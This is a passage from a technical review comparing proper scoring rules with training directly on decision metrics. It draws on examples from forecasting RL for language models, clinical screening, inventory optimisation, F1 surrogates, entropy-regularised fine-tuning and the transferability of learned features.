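The division can therefore produce class skew as well as overconfidence. The theorem gives targets for a single update, but the spreads change as the model's reports change, so it doesn't establish where training ends. It also assumes that all the reports in a group are based on the same evidence, whereas each AlphaBet sample involves its own searches.

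Ye and colleagues measured the effect by training four versions of the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division for both a Brier reward and a log reward. They tested the models on 230 events from March to May 2026. The Brier score here is the penalty summed over all outcomes, so lower is better.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Cross-entropy (nats) | Invalid forecasts, of 3,188 |
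|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

The models trained with the division did about as badly on the Brier score as a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability, which would score 0.771. Yet they named the right outcome about as often as the other models, with no significant difference. The pair trained with the log reward is the cleaner comparison, because with the Brier reward the division also led to many more invalid forecasts. Those forecasts receive the worst possible score and account for roughly half of the gap.

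Ye and colleagues traced most of the damage to miscalibration rather than to a weaker ability to tell outcomes apart. The miscalibration in these runs was overconfidence. Recalibration would therefore probably recover much of the loss, unlike in the artificial test, where many categories ended up with identical reports.

Without the division, the proper reward worked well. AlphaBet's best version raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Giving the original model the trained model's articles instead of its own lowered its score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

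### When the update has the wrong size

An update can point in almost the right direction and still do harm. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, examined a recipe called RLCD, which trains small text encoders to answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. The model's output is the whole predictive distribution, so it needs no stated confidence. For each question, RLCD works as follows:

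1. It adds random noise to the model's logits four times, giving four slightly different distributions.
2. It scores each distribution against the correct answer with a combination of proper scoring rules.
3. It moves the logits toward the noise that scored above average, after dividing the score differences by their standard deviation over the whole batch.
4. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with a fixed weight.

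Dividing every score in the batch by the same number doesn't favour some outcomes over others the way GRPO's division does. Deka measured a cosine of 0.98 between the average update and the correct gradient, where 1 would mean identical directions. But the reward term was about 3.7 times too large at the start of training and 14 to 15 times too large at the end. It grows because RLCD gradually reduces the noise from 0.4 to 0.1, which shrinks the score differences, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels that shrinkage.

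RLCD's reward term therefore outweighed cross-entropy by a factor of 5 at first and almost 20 later, when an unbiased estimate would have given 1.3. Both terms push the model toward the true probabilities, but the reward term is very noisy because it is computed from four random draws, while cross-entropy has an exact gradient.

Deka trained one biomedical encoder with several objectives and two kinds of output layer. The "residual" layer starts from the encoder's existing similarity scores, and the "cross" layer learns its scores from scratch. Accuracy in the table is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The "leave-one-out" version of RLCD drops the division and compares each score with the average of the other three.

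| Objective | Accuracy, residual | Cross-entropy after temperature scaling, residual | Accuracy, cross | Cross-entropy after temperature scaling, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.3 | 0.510 | 70.2 | 0.491 |
| RLCD as released | 65.3 | 0.548 | 67.7 | 0.527 |
| RLCD, leave-one-out | 67.8 | 0.518 | 69.2 | 0.509 |

Before temperature scaling, RLCD appeared better calibrated than cross-entropy training. With the residual layer, its ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.093 for cross-entropy training. Scaling, which used separate temperatures for different question types and numbers of options, removed this apparent advantage. With the residual layer, ECE fell to 0.038 for RLCD and 0.040 for cross-entropy training. With the cross layer, the scaled values were 0.039 and 0.038, respectively. RLCD's cross-entropy was still higher, which suggests that its outputs separated right answers from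 wrong ones less well.

The leave-one-out version recovered most of the lost accuracy with the same scoring rules, so the rules didn't cause the loss. When Deka trained with the residual layer on RLCD's reward term alone, accuracy was 65.5, almost the same as with cross-entropy added, so the cross-entropy term contributed little to accuracy in the released recipe. Deka tested one encoder with three runs per objective, and took the settings from an earlier RLCD model without tuning them for each objective. On three sets of tasks that weren't in the training data, RLCD as released scored slightly higher than cross-entropy, though results there varied a lot between runs.

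A developer can check an update for GRPO's kind of bias before training a large model. Bereket and Leskovec's artificial test needs only a small table of numbers and events with known rates. The update is biased if the stated probabilities move to 0.01 and 0.99 instead of settling at those rates. This test might not reveal RLCD's problem, because RLCD's updates point in nearly the right direction on average. Finding that problem requires measuring the size and noise of each term's gradient during training.

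## The case for training on the metric

Sometimes the metric measures what matters to the model's users. If a clinic uses a model only to decide whom to call back, accurate probabilities help only by improving those decisions. A model that could represent the true probabilities would eventually reach the best decisions through cross-entropy training too. But many models can't, and the version that fits the probabilities best may then lead to worse decisions than one trained on a metric of decision quality.

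### A simple model that decides better

Suppose a screening clinic sees three equally common kinds of patient, whose risks of having a disease are 1%, 20% and 90%. Missing a case again counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so the clinic should call back anyone with a risk above 1/11. Its model has to fit on a printed form, so it uses a single cutoff on a test result and gives one probability for patients above the cutoff and another for those below. Higher results mean higher risk, so the model must group the 20% patients with either the 1% patients or the 90% patients.

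| Model | Predicted risks | Cross-entropy | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the 1% and 20% patients | 10.5%, 90% | 0.332 | 0.63 |
| Groups the 20% and 90% patients | 1%, 55% | 0.477 | 0.33 |
| Reports every true risk | 1%, 20%, 90% | 0.294 | 0.33 |

Training on cross-entropy groups the patients with 1% and 20% risk. Their predicted risk of 10.5% is above the cut-off of 1/11, so the clinic calls everyone back. Raising the cut-off so that the clinic calls back only the patients with 90% risk would increase the cost to 0.73. Training on the cost of decisions instead groups the patients with 20% and 90% risk, and leads to the same decisions as knowing every true risk.

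Both forms are perfectly calibrated, so the cost-trained form's extra 0.145 nats are refinement loss, which recalibration can't remove. The clinic is right to accept this loss because it never needs to distinguish a patient with a 20% probability from one with a 90% probability.

The same conflict arises when the decision is a quantity. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making a decision such as how much stock to order. Estimate-then-optimise fits a distribution of demand by maximum likelihood (the general form of minimising cross-entropy), then chooses the best order for that distribution. The integrated approach fits the distribution whose best order would have cost least on past data.

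For example, suppose an unsold item costs a shop 1 and a missed sale costs 9, so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. Demand is spread evenly between 90 and 110, but the shop assumes a very differently shaped exponential distribution. Maximum likelihood fits the correct average of 100, but the 90th percentile of that exponential distribution is 230, so the shop orders far too much, at an expected cost of about 130. The integrated approach fits an average of 47, which is a very poor forecast but leads to the ideal order of 108, at an expected cost of 9.

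Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that whether the integrated approach or estimate-then-optimise does better depends on how wrong the assumed family of distributions is. They measure regret, the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision. If the family is clearly wrong, the integrated approach's regret converges to a limit no higher than that of estimate-then-optimise, and usually converges faster, at a rate of 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n* for *n* observations. If the family contains the true distribution, both methods' regret converges to zero, and maximum likelihood makes better use of the data. It can keep this advantage when the family is only slightly wrong.

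If the model is badly wrong, dropping it can be better still. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that when the model's error is large relative to the noise in the data, the best method is to choose the decision that would have cost least in the past, without fitting a distribution. The integrated approach comes second and estimate-then-optimise last. In the example, the shop would order the 90th percentile of past demand.

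*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated transport planning. Every method predicted costs with a linear model. Decisions based on least squares, which minimises squared prediction error, worsened the most as the true relationship became less linear. In the nonlinear cases, the paper's own method made better decisions than another method that predicted costs more accurately.

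### Choosing the decision rule afterwards

The alternative is to estimate probabilities with a proper loss and choose the decision rule later. This works well for a flexible model with enough data, but it fails for the printed form because no cut-off can separate patients who receive the same prediction.

Adjusting the cut-off can also fail for linear classifiers, because it shifts the boundary between the classes without turning it. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) shows this in a simulation with F0.5, a version of F1 that puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. The best straight boundary for F0.5 ran in a different direction from the boundary of a support vector machine, so no cut-off for that machine could reproduce it.

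Their own method turns F1 into a sum over separate items. If the best F1 that a type of model can achieve is *F*\*, every model of that type satisfies

2TP − *F*\* × (2TP + FP + FN) ≤ 0

with equality only for the best ones. Maximising the left-hand side therefore maximises F1, and each item now has a fixed reward or cost, which a weighted loss can approximate. The developer doesn't know *F*\* in advance, but can try a range of values and keep the model with the best F1 on held-out data.

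Training on the metric doesn't guarantee the best simple model either. Mao and colleagues' bound includes a term, the minimisability gap, that vanishes for an unrestricted model but can be large for a simple one. Training minimises a smooth surrogate, so it can miss the best simple model even when the surrogate comes from the right metric.

Small datasets can also favour direct training. Bao and Sugiyama argue that estimating probabilities takes many examples, and their direct method was most useful when samples were extremely small. Elmachtoub and colleagues found that maximum likelihood makes better use of data, but their result applies to a small family of distributions that is nearly right. A flexible model that has to learn the shape of the probabilities needs far more examples.

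### Direct training of neural networks

Neural networks can represent a much wider range of probabilities than a printed form or a straight line, so they should gain less from training directly on the metric. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics* with a method called EAST. For each input, EAST places a cut-off halfway between the two highest probabilities, so that only the top class is above it. It replaces the jump at the cut-off with a ramp, which has a usable gradient, and computes the metric from the resulting partial labels. The ramp becomes steeper during training, which brings the loss closer to the metric.

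The table compares networks that Li and colleagues trained with EAST for the metric shown with networks trained on cross-entropy.

| Dataset | F1, EAST | F1, cross-entropy | Accuracy, EAST | Accuracy, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.768 | 0.755 |
| Caltech256 | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.315 | 0.333 |
| CocktailParty | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| Adult | 0.364 | 0.148 | 0.786 | 0.782 |
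| Mammography | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Card fraud | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Most differences are small, and cross-entropy gave the best accuracy on four of the six datasets. On Caltech256, the network that EAST trained for F1 was more accurate (0.367) than the one it trained for accuracy, so the ease of optimising a surrogate can matter more than which metric it approximates. Only 0.17% of transactions in the card fraud data are fraudulent, so a batch of 1,000 contains fewer than two frauds on average. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result on this dataset to the difficulty of estimating F1 from such batches.

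The large gain on Adult is weaker evidence than it looks. Every network predicted its top class, which with two classes means a cut-off of 0.5, too high for F1. About 24% of the people in these census records are positives, so labelling everyone positive would give an F1 of about 0.39, higher than either network's. A fair test would also tune the cut-off of the cross-entropy network.

### Problems with many acceptable answers

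The case for direct training is stronger when matching the training data isn't the goal. Training data for maths problems often include only one worked solution per problem, but a checker accepts any solution that reaches the right answer. Suppose two language models each give the demonstrated solution a probability of 0.5. The first gives the remaining 0.5 to a different correct solution, and the second gives it to an incorrect one. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats on the demonstration, but the first is always right and the second is right only half the time.

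*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) constructs a case in which minimising cross-entropy selects the wrong model. Each question has two correct answers and one wrong answer. A demonstrator gives each correct answer with probability 1/2 and never gives the wrong one. One available model reports exactly these probabilities. For each question, every other model gives 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong answer. If no question appears twice in training, one of these models gives 5/8 to the demonstrated answer every time. Its training cross-entropy is 0.470 nats, compared with 0.693 for the true probabilities, so training selects it even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

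This example is a form of overfitting. The selected model has an expected cross-entropy of 1.27 nats on fresh answers from the same demonstrator, so the overfitting would show up on validation data. Dhanakshirur and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Joshi and colleagues that is closer to the printed form. In that result, minimising cross-entropy doesn't reliably teach a model to answer correctly if the model can't represent the demonstrator's distribution.

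For each token, their remedy adds to the loss a constant λ times the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. This penalty discourages the model from spreading probability over continuations that nobody demonstrated. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions and measured how often the checker accepted the model's answer.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, best penalty | Best λ |
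|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

Every penalty tested beat plain cross-entropy, though on the Python tasks the gain shrank to about one point at λ = 6. Training on final answers without the worked solutions removed most of the gain. This fits the paper's explanation, since a problem has many correct solutions but only one correct final answer.

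The penalised loss is not a proper scoring rule. If two continuations have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the report that minimises the expected loss is about 0.90 and 0.10 with λ = 1, and 0.99 and 0.01 with λ = 8. With λ = 8, expected cross-entropy is 1.47 nats, compared with 0.61 for reporting the true probabilities. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how much of this distortion occurred in practice. The distortion may not matter to someone who wants a program that passes its tests.

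Training directly on the checker's verdict raised accuracy by 27 points in Fan and colleagues' maths experiments. A developer would need a very good reason to give up that much accuracy for better probabilities.

### One threshold or many

Accuracy evaluates decisions at a single threshold, while a proper score averages the cost of decisions over many thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this 1966 result to choose metrics suited to different uses. If a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, a user should act when the predicted risk is above *c*. At *c* = 1/2 both errors cost the same, so the average cost is half the error rate, and minimising it maximises accuracy.

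Now suppose many users rely on the same predictions, with values of *c* spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the model predicts a risk of *s* and the event happens, every user with *c* above *s* has failed to act and pays 1 − *c*. Their average cost is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *s*)²/2

which is half the squared error. If the event doesn't happen, the users with *c* below *s* pay *c* each, for an average of *s*²/2. The squared error is therefore twice the average cost across these users. Flores and colleagues' formula leaves out the factor of two, but this doesn't change how models compare.

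The log loss weights each user by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead. When the event happens, the total is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = ∫ₛ¹ 1/*c* d*c* = −ln *s*

This puts much more weight on extreme thresholds. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets about as much weight as the range from 0.01 to 0.09, while under squared error it gets less than 1% of the total.

Of the two printed forms, the cost-trained one does better at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.20, and the cross-entropy one does better between 0.20 and 0.90. Outside those ranges they do equally well. The cross-entropy form scores better on cross-entropy because that measure counts all these thresholds, including many that the clinic will never use.

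### When costs change or the system can abstain

If the clinic's costs change, the advantage can reverse. A second clinic that considers both errors equally bad needs a threshold of 0.5. The cost-trained form would classify 70% of its patients correctly, and the cross-entropy form 90%. Changing the cut-off would not help, because the cost-trained form no longer distinguishes a patient with a 20% probability from one with a 90% probability. If each clinic needed a different threshold, the developer would have to train and maintain a separate model for each, whereas one model with good probabilities could serve them all.

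A system that can abstain needs confidence estimates that distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a 95% chance of being right and 50 with a 55% chance. The penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for passing a question to a person. With the true probabilities, the model answers the easy questions and passes on the hard ones, for an expected penalty of 12.5. A model that gives the same answers but is always 99% confident never abstains, and its expected penalty is 25. Recalibrating its confidence to 75% makes it pass on every question, for a penalty of 20. All three would have the same accuracy if they had to answer every question.

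Proper scores have the opposite weakness, since they count thresholds that nobody would use. Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for this in 2017. Flores and colleagues respond with scores that average the loss only over a plausible range of thresholds. To compute one, the developer moves every prediction outside the range to its nearer end, calculates the usual score, and subtracts what perfect predictions would score after the same adjustment. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats some different predictions as equal. With a range of 1.66% to 3%, for example, predicted risks of 5% and 60% both count as 3%.

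They chose that range for a study of breast cancer risk because guidelines disagree about the risk at which a woman should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. An XGBoost model trained with a threshold of 2% had a log loss of 0.193, compared with 0.155 for ordinary XGBoost. But its bounded log loss within the range was lower, 0.0123 compared with 0.0153.

Ordinary XGBoost and two logistic regressions had identical bounded scores, which suggests that all three led to nearly the same decision for almost every woman. The comparison doesn't include recalibrated versions of these models, so part of the advantage of training on the metric may come from correcting an error in predicted risks that recalibration could also have fixed.

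Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey the metrics for binary classifiers in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and appeared in more than half the papers at each. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was more common. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

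The survey concludes that evaluation practice doesn't match real uses, where people mostly make independent decisions with uncertain costs. It counted metrics, not uses, so it can't establish how common the mismatch is. It does show that few researchers would notice if a method improved accuracy but made the predicted probabilities worse.

### Reusing a model for other tasks

Choosing a loss by accuracy can also remove information that other tasks need. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a 50-layer image network on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They reused the output of its last hidden layer as fixed features for a simple classifier on other image collections. In a separate test, they retrained the whole network on each new collection.

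| Loss on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Car models, fixed features | Flowers, fixed features | Average after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 75.3% | 85.1% |

All the alternative losses gave higher accuracy than softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet, but their fixed features were worse on most other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found that these losses pulled the classes further apart and made the network's representations of images within a class more similar. This helps with the original classes but discards differences within a class that a new task may depend on. The differences between losses were confined to the last few layers and mostly disappeared after full retraining.

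None of these losses is accuracy itself, and sigmoid cross-entropy is a proper loss for each class separately. The experiment is therefore evidence about selecting a loss by accuracy, not about improper losses. A developer who chose a loss by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected the one that produced the most reusable features.

### When each choice is reasonable

Training on the metric is reasonable when the metric is the actual goal, the model has one stable use, and direct training beats cross-entropy training in a fair comparison. A fair comparison uses the same model trained on cross-entropy, with its cut-off or other decision rule tuned on held-out data for the same metric. If the two perform about equally, the cross-entropy version is better because its probabilities remain useful for other decisions. Direct training is most likely to have a clear advantage when a simple model fits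 the data badly or when there are too few examples to estimate probabilities well.

Estimating probabilities first is the better default when costs are unknown, differ between users or may change, and when the system can abstain. It requires a model flexible enough to distinguish the cases those decisions depend on. If the costs are uncertain but within a known range, a bounded score is a sensible compromise for choosing between models.

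When a language model's answers can be checked, the gains in accuracy usually justify training it on correctness. A developer who also needs reliable confidence estimates can add a reward that scores the model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, or use the trained model to answer and the model from before that training to estimate probabilities.
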